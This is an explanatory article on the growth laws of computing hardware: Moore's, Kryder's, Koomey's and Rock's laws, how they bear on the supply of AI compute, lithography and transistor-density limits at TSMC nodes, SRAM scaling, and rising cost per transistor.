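# Moore's, Kryder's, Koomey's and Rock's laws: limits on the growth of computing supply

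## What the laws measure and how their growth rates compare

Moore's, Kryder's, Koomey's and Rock's laws each describe a quantity in computer hardware that grew by a roughly steady percentage every year for decades. Moore's law covers the number of transistors on a chip, Kryder's the data stored per square inch of disk, Koomey's the computing done per unit of electricity, and Rock's the price of a chip factory. The first three trends made computing cheap enough to put in a phone or a dishwasher, and the industry paid for this partly by building more expensive factories.

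AI forecasts depend on whether computing keeps getting cheaper, which is uncertain. Developers have made much of their progress by using more computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grows about 3.5-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that developers get roughly 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. To keep up the fivefold pace for three more years, a developer would have to multiply its training budget by 43 if computing keeps getting cheaper at that rate, and by 125 if its price stops falling. Better algorithms and data also contribute to progress, so a stall in hardware would not stop AI by itself, but it would make the same growth in computing far more expensive.

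The four laws, and a fifth that concerns software, come down to a sentence each:

- Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
- Kryder's law is the observation that the areal density of hard disks, meaning the bits they store per square inch, grows at least as fast as that; Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported in 2005 a thousandfold rise within fifteen years.
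- Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubles about every 1.6 years, a trend that Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) traced back to 1946 in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*.
- Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, though Ross (2003), in *5 Commandments*, words it as the cost of the tools.
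- Wirth's law is the complaint that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster, which Wirth printed in 1995 in *A Plea for Lean Software* and credited to Reiser.

None of these is a law of physics. Ross distinguishes engineers' rules of thumb from laws in the strict sense, such as Ohm's law, which relates the voltage across a component to its resistance and the current through it. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) describes Moore's law as "not a mathematical theorem nor a law of physics". Such a trend lasts as long as engineers keep finding improvements and somebody keeps paying for them. Wirth added that people state computing's laws in such general terms that they are "neither provable nor refutable". Most of them become refutable once they are defined exactly.

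### How a chip gets made

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip contains many transistors wired together on silicon. Chipmakers build the transistors and wiring on a silicon disc called a wafer by printing patterns with light and then etching and depositing material, layer by layer. They then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A chip is one or more dies in a protective package.

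Defects ruin some dice. The share that work is the yield, which IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* put at around 20 percent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 percent by 2015. A wafer costs the same to process however many of its dice work, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each working transistor. Yield also limits how large chipmakers make their dice, because defects land more or less at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one.

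A chip factory is called a fab, and a leading-edge fab makes chips on the newest process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) describes the classic step from one node to the next as a 30 percent cut in the smallest dimension that the equipment can reliably print. Area is proportional to the square of length, and 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, so the same circuit then fits into about half the space. Node names once gave the size of an actual feature but no longer do, so the name of N2, a node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, doesn't mean that anything on the chip measures two nanometres.

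### Four quantities behind one name

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, found that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had doubled about once a year. Components included resistors and capacitors as well as transistors. He expected this pace to last at least ten years and called the longer run "a bit more uncertain". In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

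The popular meaning of Moore's law then changed. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi traces it from components at minimum cost to transistors per chip, doubling every 18 months, in the 1980s, then to microprocessor power at the start of the 1990s, and later to computing power at a fixed cost. Mollick (2006) notes that such differences make it hard to treat the law as a single prediction. Tuomi argues that the law "never was valid" and became popular partly because people could choose the data that suited them. That seems too harsh for transistor counts, since Koomey and colleagues show that the number per microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. But it is a fair criticism of the looser versions, which conflate at least four quantities.

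Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. A designer can increase the number of transistors per chip without increasing density by using more silicon. Nvidia's Rubin, an accelerator (a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI), has 336 billion transistors spread across two joined dice, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Cost per transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Higher density lowers it and more expensive wafers raise it, so density can keep rising after cost per transistor stops falling. IEEE Spectrum reported that in the decade before 2015, the area of a transistor shrank about 25 percent a year while the cost of manufacturing a given area of silicon rose about 10 percent a year. Cost per transistor therefore fell about 17 percent a year (0.75 × 1.10 =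 0.825). It would have stayed flat if the cost of a given area had risen by a third each year.

Speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second, closely followed density for a while, because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. This stopped in the early 2000s, when transistors had become so small that current leaked through them when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Designers have since got much of their extra performance from putting several processor cores on a chip. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never made the familiar claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months. They also find that the claim fits personal computers rather well, with a doubling time of 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. Flamm, working from software benchmarks, finds that processors improved much more slowly after 2000 than in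 the late 1990s. Both findings can be right, because a 34-year average can include a much slower final decade.

Price-performance is the peak number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It is the most important measure for forecasting computing supply and the least directly tied to transistors, because it depends on what sellers charge. Epoch AI estimates that the H100, an Nvidia accelerator, sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on an H100 bought 25 percent more performance in 2025 than in 2023, although the chip's density and speed had not changed. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's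 profit.

### From a yearly rate to a doubling time

Some sources give growth as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate. Converting between them takes one line of algebra. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year grows by a factor of (1 + g)^T in T years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

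and in the other direction g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

A quantity that grows 41 percent a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.41 = 0.693 / 0.344 = 2.0 years, which is Moore's 1975 rate. At 8.5 percent a year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.085 = 0.693 / 0.0816, which is coincidentally also 8.5 years. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies a quantity by 31 and the slower one by 2.3.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Example |
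|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8.5 years | 2.3-fold | a trend that has nearly stalled |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7-fold | Rock's law |
| 41% | 2 years | 31-fold | Moore's law, 1975 version |
| 56% | 1.57 years | 83-fold | Koomey's law, 1946 to 2009 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold | Moore's law, 1965 version |

For a quantity that falls, such as cost per transistor, the same method gives a halving time, with 1 − d in place of 1 + g, where d is the yearly decline, and the sign reversed. A cost that halves every three years falls by 21 percent a year. Flamm calculates this rate from the classic three-year node cycle, assuming that the cost of processing silicon stays flat. A common mistake is to divide 50 percent by three, which gives 17 percent.

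A doubling time also depends on the years measured. Disk density grew from about 100 million bits per square inch in 1990 to 110 billion in 2005, according to Scientific American, doubling about every year and a half. From 1956 to 2014, it grew 41 percent a year, according to StorageNewsletter, doubling about every two years. Small errors in the growth rate also compound over time. Using twelve quarters of data since 2023, Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent. Over ten years, the low end of that interval would give a 22-fold gain and the high end a 159-fold gain.

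### Where the laws enter the supply of computing

What the world can compute depends on all these quantities at once, and a simple identity holds them together:

new computing capacity in a year = spending on hardware × price-performance

Spending in dollars multiplied by price-performance in operations per second per dollar gives computing capacity in operations per second. This is true by definition, since Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the total performance of the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them. The formula is useful because it splits growth into a part that comes from money and a part that comes from technology and pricing. Adding up Epoch AI's sales estimates for three quarters gives the figures below, with capacity counted in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match it).

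| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Capacity sold, millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 5.4 |

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the computing capacity sold per quarter rose about fortyfold. Spending rose 16-fold and price-performance 2.5-fold, so most of the increase came from higher spending. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, however, price-performance grew 1.8-fold and spending 1.6-fold, as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The figures count chips sold, not chips in service, and use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach.

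New capacity also differs from installed computing capacity, the total operations per second of all hardware in service. Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity tripled in 2025, and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. If one ignores retired machines, these estimates imply that 2025 added twice the capacity in service at the end of 2024, and that about three quarters of that earlier capacity had been added during 2024.

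Money cannot buy chips that fabs have not made, or run them without electricity. Two physical ceilings therefore sit above the identity, and new capacity cannot exceed either:

- the number of chips that factories can deliver × the performance of each chip
- the electric power available for new hardware × its energy efficiency, in operations per joule

When factories fall behind demand, buyers bid up chip prices, and price-performance drops until the identity balances at a lower level of output. Electricity limits supply more directly, because a chip without power adds no computing capacity. The power required is no longer minor. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared the power capacity of the world's AI hardware with the peak power use of New York State.

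Moore's law and cost per transistor affect price-performance and the performance of each chip. Rock's law affects how many fabs the industry can afford, and therefore how many chips it can make. Koomey's law governs how much computing a given supply of power can support. Kryder's law concerns storage, which the identity leaves out, though computers still need it. Wirth's law concerns the software that runs on the hardware. If software needs twice as many operations for the same task, doubling capacity gets no extra work done.

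## Moore's law: how many transistors fit on a chip

Fabs can process a limited number of wafers a year, so the number of transistors on each square millimetre of silicon helps determine how much computing they can deliver. In the classic years of Moore's law, a new process node doubled that number. TSMC's next full node will raise it by about 23 percent.

### Moore's forecast and his revision

In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on circuits with about 50 components. Moore explained that adding components to a simple circuit spreads the cost of one piece of silicon and one package over more of them, so the cost of each falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. Past a certain size, the yield drops and the cost per component rises again. Better manufacturing kept increasing the lowest-cost size. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965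 cost each, and 65,000 in 1975.

Moore drew his line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Growing from 50 to 65,000 components in ten years, as he forecast, takes a little over ten doublings, or about one a year. The forecast did not require finer printing. Moore calculated that the tolerances of 1965 allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. Manufacturers mainly had to learn to make large circuits without defects, which he thought needed only engineering effort.

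Ten years later, the yearly doubling had roughly held. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold from the first planar transistor of 1959 to a 16,384-bit memory chip in 1975. Moore (1975), by then at Intel, attributed the rise to three causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*.

| Cause, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
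| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean wasting less of the chip's area. Wiring and the gaps that isolate components took up much of the surface of early circuits, and designers had steadily filled that space with working parts. The 1975 memory chip needed no electrical contacts inside its array and was close to the densest layout possible. Moore thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four, but he expected dies to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer. Larger dies and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, so his forecast of a doubling every two years by the end of the decade was slightly cautious.

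Moore's 1975 paper is still a good guide to the present because it treats Moore's law as a sum of separate trends that can run out one at a time. The gains from cleverer design faded first. Dies have since reached the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and line widths now shrink slowly.

### Printing smaller features

A lithography machine projects a pattern through lenses or mirrors onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines, gives the smallest feature they can print as

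CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest line or gap. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process, such as the coating and the shape of the light source, and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

Engineers can therefore shorten the wavelength, enlarge the aperture or lower k1 towards its minimum. The biggest single change came from cutting the wavelength from 193 nanometres in the best deep ultraviolet machines to 13.5 in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. High-NA EUV uses the same wavelength but raises the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With k1 at 0.32, ordinary EUV prints features as small as 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 13 nanometres, and High-NA prints them as small as 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 7.9.

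| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Floor at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Resolution quoted for the machine (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | over 30 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10.2 | 13 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6.1 | 8 |
| "Hyper-NA" EUV, on the drawing board | 13.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | none yet |

Moving from 13 to 8 nanometres would let a chipmaker fit (13 / 8)² = 2.6 times as many features into the same area, if every part of the chip shrank in proportion. *Next step in Moore's law* (2024), a paper on the High-NA machine, forecasts that the machine will extend Moore's law by at least another decade.

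The formula limits a single exposure, so a chipmaker can print finer features than this limit allows by splitting one dense pattern across several exposures, each offset from the last. This technique, called multipatterning, takes more time and adds chances for error. In *Turning another EUVL resolution knob*, Hogan (2025) reported that Steven Carson, who leads Intel's work on its High-NA tool, argued for the new machines by saying that they avoid "excessive multipatterning". Chipmakers weigh the extra exposures against the price of the machine.

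TSMC has so far chosen the extra exposures. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*, the company will adopt High-NA only in 2030, probably for a node called A10 or A11. The article also reports that High-NA optics halve the area that one exposure covers. Dies for AI accelerators already fill a full exposure, so their designers would have to cut the dies in two or join two exposures precisely. TSMC's decision to wait suggests that its next few nodes need other improvements more than finer light.

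### New transistor shapes and power from the back

Current in a transistor runs from a source to a drain through a strip of silicon called the channel, and an electrode called the gate switches the channel on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat and the gate sits on top of it. As chipmakers shortened the channel, the drain's electric field reached further into it, and current leaked through the silicon furthest from the gate. Chipmakers responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In the FinFET, which they adopted in the early 2010s, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate over three sides. In the nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one.

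A gate that controls the channel better allows the channel to be shorter, so transistors can sit closer together. Stacked sheets also carry more current over the same area of silicon, so a circuit needs less width. TSMC moved to nanosheets with its N2 node and Intel with 18A. Nanosheet gates already surround the channel on all four sides, so any further gain of this kind has to come from the channel's material or from stacking whole transistors.

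Moving the power supply to the back of the chip also saves space, though only once. On most chips, the wires that deliver power take up room that signal wires could use in the layers above the transistors. Backside power delivery instead brings power up through the underside of the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*, this lets designers make transistors smaller and supplies them with power better. TSMC will introduce it with A16, a version of its 2-nanometre technology with 7 to 10 percent higher chip density. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that A16 has slipped to 2027.

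### Where density stands

N2 has been in production since the last quarter of 2025 (Schilling, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, 2026). Customers can already design chips for its successor, A14, which should reach mass production in the second half of 2028. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that A14's logic circuits, which calculate rather than store data, are 23 percent denser than those of N2P, an improved version of N2. A13, due a year after A14, is A14 shrunk by 3 percent in each direction, which saves about 6 percent of the area.

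Even a 6 percent shrink is worth having. In *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, the technology writer 大原 (2026) calculates that, for a die of 20 by 30 millimetres, it raises the number of dies on a wafer from 93 to 98 and the number of working dies from 53 to 57 at a typical defect rate.

N2P enters production in the second half of 2026, two years before A14, so the doubling time from N2P is 2 × ln 2 / ln 1.23 = 6.7 years. But TSMC quotes the same 23 percent density gain for A14 over plain N2, so N2P added no density. Measured from late 2025, when customers first got that density, the interval is about 2.9 years and the doubling time is 9.7 years.

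| Step | Density gain | Years between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2, whole chip | 15% | 2.0 | 9.9 years |
| N2P to A14, logic | 23% | 2.0 | 6.7 years |
| N2 to A14, logic | 23% | 2.9 | 9.7 years |
| N2 to A13, logic | 30% | 3.9 | 10.3 years |

Ten years is the fairer estimate of the doubling time, and the step from N3E to N2 implies the same figure. At that rate density rises about 7 percent a year, compared with 41 percent in Moore's 1975 forecast. The A14 and A13 figures are TSMC's targets for chips not yet on sale.

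### Why memory lags

Much of a modern processor is SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that keeps data close to the circuits that use it. SRAM has shrunk far less than logic. Schilling puts the gain in its density at 6 percent from N5 to N3E, 11 percent from N3E to N2 and 28 percent from N2 to A14, which will hold about 48 megabits per square millimetre. Together, these gains will have raised SRAM density by half in the eight years after N5 entered production in 2020, a doubling time of more than 13 years.

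Most of the early gains in memory density evidently came from shrinking the circuits that support the memory cells. Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) gives the area of TSMC's densest cell, which stores one bit in six transistors, as about 0.021 square micrometres on N5, N3 and N2. At that size, cells covering the whole surface would store 48 megabits per square millimetre. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported 38 for N2, so cells fill about 80 percent of a memory block and supporting circuits fill the rest. A14 shrinks the cell to under 0.017 square micrometres.

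Some caution is warranted because a smaller cell has been reported before. In late 2024, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a cell of 0.0175 square micrometres for N2, but the N2 memory that TSMC described in February 2025 still had a cell of 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC will present the A14 cell at a conference on 12 December 2026, according to IT之家's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026).

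An SRAM cell is harder to shrink than logic because of how it holds a bit. It uses two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and each one's output feeds the other's input, which holds both outputs steady. This works reliably only if their transistors match closely. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that as transistors approach atomic dimensions, manufacturing tolerances make them match less well and shrink the margin between a 1 and a 0. Logic suffers much less because every stage restores the signal to full strength before passing it on. The paper concludes that engineers can no longer make smaller SRAM cells. If A14 arrives as planned, its smaller cells will show that conclusion to be wrong, but the paper's related claim that the cost per byte has flattened could still hold, because that cost also depends on wafer prices.

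Memory and analog circuits can limit the density gain of a whole chip. TSMC's "chip density" assumes a chip that is half logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, such as those that handle outside signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. If the analog part does not shrink at all, the same chip on A14 needs 0.5 / 1.23 + 0.3 / 1.28 + 0.2 = 0.84 of its former area. That is a density gain of 1.19, close to the 1.2 that TSMC advertises. If neither SRAM nor analog circuits shrank, even infinitely dense logic could only double the chip's density.

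### How small silicon can go

Electrons can pass straight through a barrier that is thin enough, an effect called tunnelling. In a transistor that is switched off, the channel is the barrier. For a barrier of constant height, the probability that an electron gets through is roughly

P ≈ exp(−2L × √(2m(U − E)) / ħ)

where L is the length of the channel, m the effective mass of the electron in silicon, U − E the height of the barrier above the electron's energy, and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, illustrate the effect with a mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron and a barrier of half an electronvolt. With those values the exponent is −3.16 for every nanometre of channel. A 10-nanometre channel lets through about 2 electrons in 10¹⁴ attempts and a 5-nanometre channel about 1 in 7 million. Each nanometre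 that a designer removes multiplies the leakage by about 24.

Bharadwaj and colleagues say tunnelling becomes serious when gates are shorter than 5 nanometres. Silicon gates are now approaching 10 nanometres, which *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) gives as the practical limit, partly because electrons in a very thin silicon channel collide with defects at its surface. So gate length can perhaps halve once more. But contacts and insulation also take up part of the distance from one transistor to the next. Chipmakers can still shrink those, which is one reason density keeps rising while gate length hardly changes.

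Silicon's crystal structure repeats every 0.54 nanometres. In 1975, when Moore wrote that chips were still far from the limits set by the atomic structure of matter, a 5-micrometre line was about 9,000 repeats wide. An 8-nanometre line is 15 repeats wide, so making it one repeat too narrow changes its width by 7 percent, compared with a hundredth of a percent for the 1975 line. Neighbouring transistors therefore behave differently even when the factory works almost perfectly, and SRAM cells fail first because they need matched pairs of transistors.

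### Ways to add density

Some of the ways past these limits put more transistors on each square millimetre of processed silicon. The most important is the complementary FET, or CFET. CMOS logic pairs n-type and p-type transistors, which now lie side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other on the same wafer. This could at most halve a circuit's area, and the real gain will be smaller because wires still have to reach the lower transistor.

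TSMC's 2026 roadmap appears to go straight to CFETs. 大原 notes that in 2025 the company still planned an intermediate design, the forksheet, which puts an insulating wall between the n-type and p-type sheets so that they can sit closer together. 大原 suggests that the forksheet saved too little space to justify the loss of performance, and reports that TSMC has demonstrated the world's smallest working SRAM cell made of CFETs. The Belgian research centre imec expects CFETs to become viable at what it calls the 0.7-nanometre node, and its roadmap extends to 0.3 nanometres by 2038, according to Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

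Other researchers want to replace the silicon in the channel. Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide form sheets one molecular layer thick, which still conduct well when silicon that thin does not. The gate can control the whole sheet, so the channel could be only a few nanometres long without leaking much. Engineers can also make many such materials below 400 °C, cool enough to add them on top of finished silicon circuits, which would allow several layers of logic on one wafer.

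Two-dimensional semiconductors are still far from mass production. Researchers had built a 1-bit microprocessor from them by 2017 and have since built more complex ones. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a test of readiness in which transistors with gates shorter than 10 nanometres must match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures at once, including current, contact resistance and variation across about a hundred devices. No published result has passed this test. The best results come from individual devices, but a chip needs billions of transistors that behave alike.

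Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, have a similar problem. Electrons pass through them almost without scattering, and their small diameter gives the gate excellent control. But about a third of the tubes from uncontrolled growth are metallic and never switch off. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that a nanotube transistor would need 50 to 200 parallel tubes per micrometre of width to compete with silicon, so manufacturers would have to remove nearly every metallic tube. Tunnelling already occurs in 5-nanometre nanotube devices in the laboratory. The main benefit of nanotubes is faster and more efficient switching, with a modest gain in density.

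### Ways to add silicon

Chipmakers can also put more silicon into each product. TSMC already makes packages with 5.5 times the area of a reticle, the largest die one exposure can print. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory, and a 40-reticle version in 2029. Going from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years doubles the package area every year and a half, faster than Moore's law has required since 1975. The company will also stack one A14 die on another from 2029.

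None of this changes how many transistors fit on a square millimetre of silicon. A package with 2.5 times the area needs about 2.5 times the silicon, so a fab running at full capacity can supply silicon for fewer packages. Stacking two dies saves space on the circuit board, but the fab still has to process both.

Transistors on separate dies are also less useful than transistors on the same die, because less data can pass between them. In a comparison by Dayo and colleagues, wires within a 5-nanometre chip carry 131 terabytes a second, the tightest method of bonding two dies together carries 2.5 terabytes, and the solder bumps that attach memory stacks carry 1.2 terabytes. Designers therefore try to split a processor where little data has to cross. SRAM is a natural candidate for a separate die, and AMD has stacked cache memory on its processors. TSMC's densest SRAM cell is the same size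 on N2 as on the older N5, so designers can leave the memory on N5 and lose little space.

Trakarnvanich and colleagues cite Apple's M3 Ultra, which has 184 billion transistors, as an example of continued transistor scaling. But much of that count comes from joining two dies, and the same is true of Nvidia's Rubin.

### Has the law ended?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Moore's law dead in 2022, while Pat Gelsinger, who then ran Intel, insisted it was alive. They reached different conclusions about the same chips because they were counting different things.

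Those who share Gelsinger's view can point to planned advances in backside power, CFETs and finer lithography, each with a date or at least a node attached. They can also point to packages, which are growing faster than Moore's law. Moore's 1965 article itself suggested that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected", and modern accelerators are built much this way.

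But Moore offered that as an alternative to the single low-cost circuit that his curve tracked. Intel's *Press Kit* also defines the law in terms of one integrated circuit and a "minimal rise in cost". Joining more dies in a package doesn't meet that definition, because each extra die costs about as much as the last. Huang therefore has the stronger argument by Intel's own definition.

If the optimists' roadmap is met in full, transistor density will be 2.4 times higher by mid-2038 if it keeps doubling every 9.7 years from late 2025, and 4.9 times higher if CFETs add a full doubling on top. Moore's 1975 pace would have multiplied density by 76 over the same period.

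On 5 December 2026, *TSMC accelera sui chip a 1 nanometro* (Violante, 2026) relayed claims in the Taiwanese press that TSMC, with help from suppliers and research centres, has cut the development time of A10, its 1-nanometre-class node, from 28 months to 22. The claim did not come from TSMC, and A10 will come after A14 and A13. Shorter development will speed up density growth only if TSMC also releases nodes more often. Even with a 23 percent gain every 22 months, density would take about six years to double.

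## Cost per transistor: whether smaller transistors are still cheaper

Smaller transistors are cheaper only if the number that fit on a wafer rises by a larger percentage than the wafer's cost. Press reports suggest that an A14 wafer will carry 23 percent more transistors than an N2 wafer and cost 50 percent more, in which case each transistor will cost about 22 percent more. For most of the history of Moore's law, the cost per transistor fell. Moore said in 2015 that his message in 1965 had been that integrated circuits were "the road to less-expensive electronics". Holt (2016), who ran Intel's manufacturing at the time, quoted the remark in *Moore's Law* and argued that Intel's transistors were still getting cheaper.

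### From wafer to transistor

A chipmaker pays to process a whole wafer but can sell only the dies that work, so

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

大原 estimates that a wafer holds 93 dies of 20 by 30 millimetres and that 53 of them work. At $30,000 a wafer, each working die costs $566, compared with $323 if all 93 worked.

Die size nearly drops out of the formula. Doubling the area of a die doubles the transistors on it and halves the number of dies per wafer, so die size matters only through the yield and the space lost at the wafer's edge. For two nodes that use wafers of the same size,

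new cost / old cost = ratio of wafer costs / (ratio of densities × ratio of yields)

A shrink therefore lowers the cost per transistor only if density, adjusted for yield, rises faster than wafer cost. According to SemiWiki, the industry's old rule of thumb was that a new node gave twice as many transistors on a wafer that cost 15 percent more. Cost per transistor would then fall to 1.15 / 2 = 0.58 of its previous level, a saving of 42 percent. SemiWiki puts the saving at about 35 percent, which would fit a density gain closer to 1.8 times than 2.

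The cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon rose slowly, partly because manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers, which spread each processing step over more silicon. Flamm cites an estimate that this cost rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, and improving yields offset some of that. The most recent move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node, but that node arrived in 2012 without them.

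Higher density then had to offset the whole increase in processing cost, and for a while it did so easily. On Intel's figures, which Flamm read off a 2015 chart, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. Over the same period, the area per transistor shrank to about 4 percent of its 2002 level, so cost per transistor fell to about 11 percent. A 23 percent density gain can offset only a 23 percent rise in processing cost per square millimetre.

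### What an A14 transistor may cost

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so all the prices below are estimates by journalists, analysts and suppliers. When reports of a price rise circulated in September 2026, TSMC replied that it does not comment on pricing, according to NOWnews' *iPhone明年恐又漲？*.

The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* gives an estimate of $45,000 for an A14 wafer, against about $30,000 for N2. With 23 percent more transistors per square millimetre,

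(45,000 / 30,000) / 1.23 = 1.22

so a transistor on A14 would cost about 22 percent more than one on N2, before any difference in yield. The result depends heavily on the wafer price.

| Assumption | A14 wafer price | Cost per transistor compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Press estimate, logic only | $45,000 | 22% higher |
| Press estimate, TSMC's mixed chip (density gain 1.2) | $45,000 | 25% higher |
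| Press estimate, logic only, yield a tenth lower than N2's | $45,000 | 36% higher |
| Break-even, logic only | $36,900 | the same |
| A price rise of 10 to 20 percent, logic only | $33,000 to $36,000 | 2 to 11% lower |

The $45,000 figure is shaky, because it comes from a rumour that reports have tied to different processes. It goes back at least to June 2025, when TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) applied it to the 1.4-nanometre process, A14, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* applied the same rumour to A16, reasoning that it was too early to discuss A14 prices. If the figure is for A16, transistors on that process would cost 36 to 40 percent more than on N2, since its chip density is only 7 to 10 percent higher.

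A similar rumour, that N2 wafers would cost 50 percent more than N3 wafers, turned out too high. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) put the increase at 10 to 20 percent over an average N3 price of $25,000 to $27,000. The last row of the table shows how an increase of that size would affect A14.

Even the price of a node already on sale is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts an N3 wafer at around $18,500 and notes that prices vary with the customer and the volume. N2 is 15 percent denser than N3E, so an N2 transistor costs within 4 percent of an N3 one at TechNode's prices and 41 percent more at Tom's Hardware's. Outsiders can't tell from wafer prices alone whether the cost per transistor began to rise at N2 or has yet to rise.

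### Analysts who think the cost has turned

Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, modelled the cost of a billion transistors on a large single-die AI chip. He estimated about $5.4 at N5 and between the high single digits and the low teens at A16, with $11 as the middle of the range. He pieced the inputs together from many sources, so he is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures, but even the bottom of his A16 range is well above $5.4. At $11, the cost would double between N5's start in 2020 and A16's in 2027, a rise of about 11 percent a year.

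Bajarin sells the full model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily test its inputs, but press estimates of wafer prices allow a rough check. If an N5 wafer costs about $15,000, as Tom's Hardware reported, $5.4 per billion transistors implies 2.8 trillion working transistors per wafer. If an A16 wafer costs $45,000, $11 per billion implies 4.1 trillion. The wafer price would triple while the number of working transistors rose by about half. Even if an A16 wafer cost only $36,000, those 4.1 trillion transistors would cost $8.8 per billion, 63 percent more than on N5. So the rise in cost per transistor since N5 looks fairly robust, unlike the change from any one node to the next.

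Bajarin thinks cost per transistor nearly stopped falling several nodes ago and started rising with N2 and A16. He blames the cost of leading-edge factories and the poor yields of very large AI dies.

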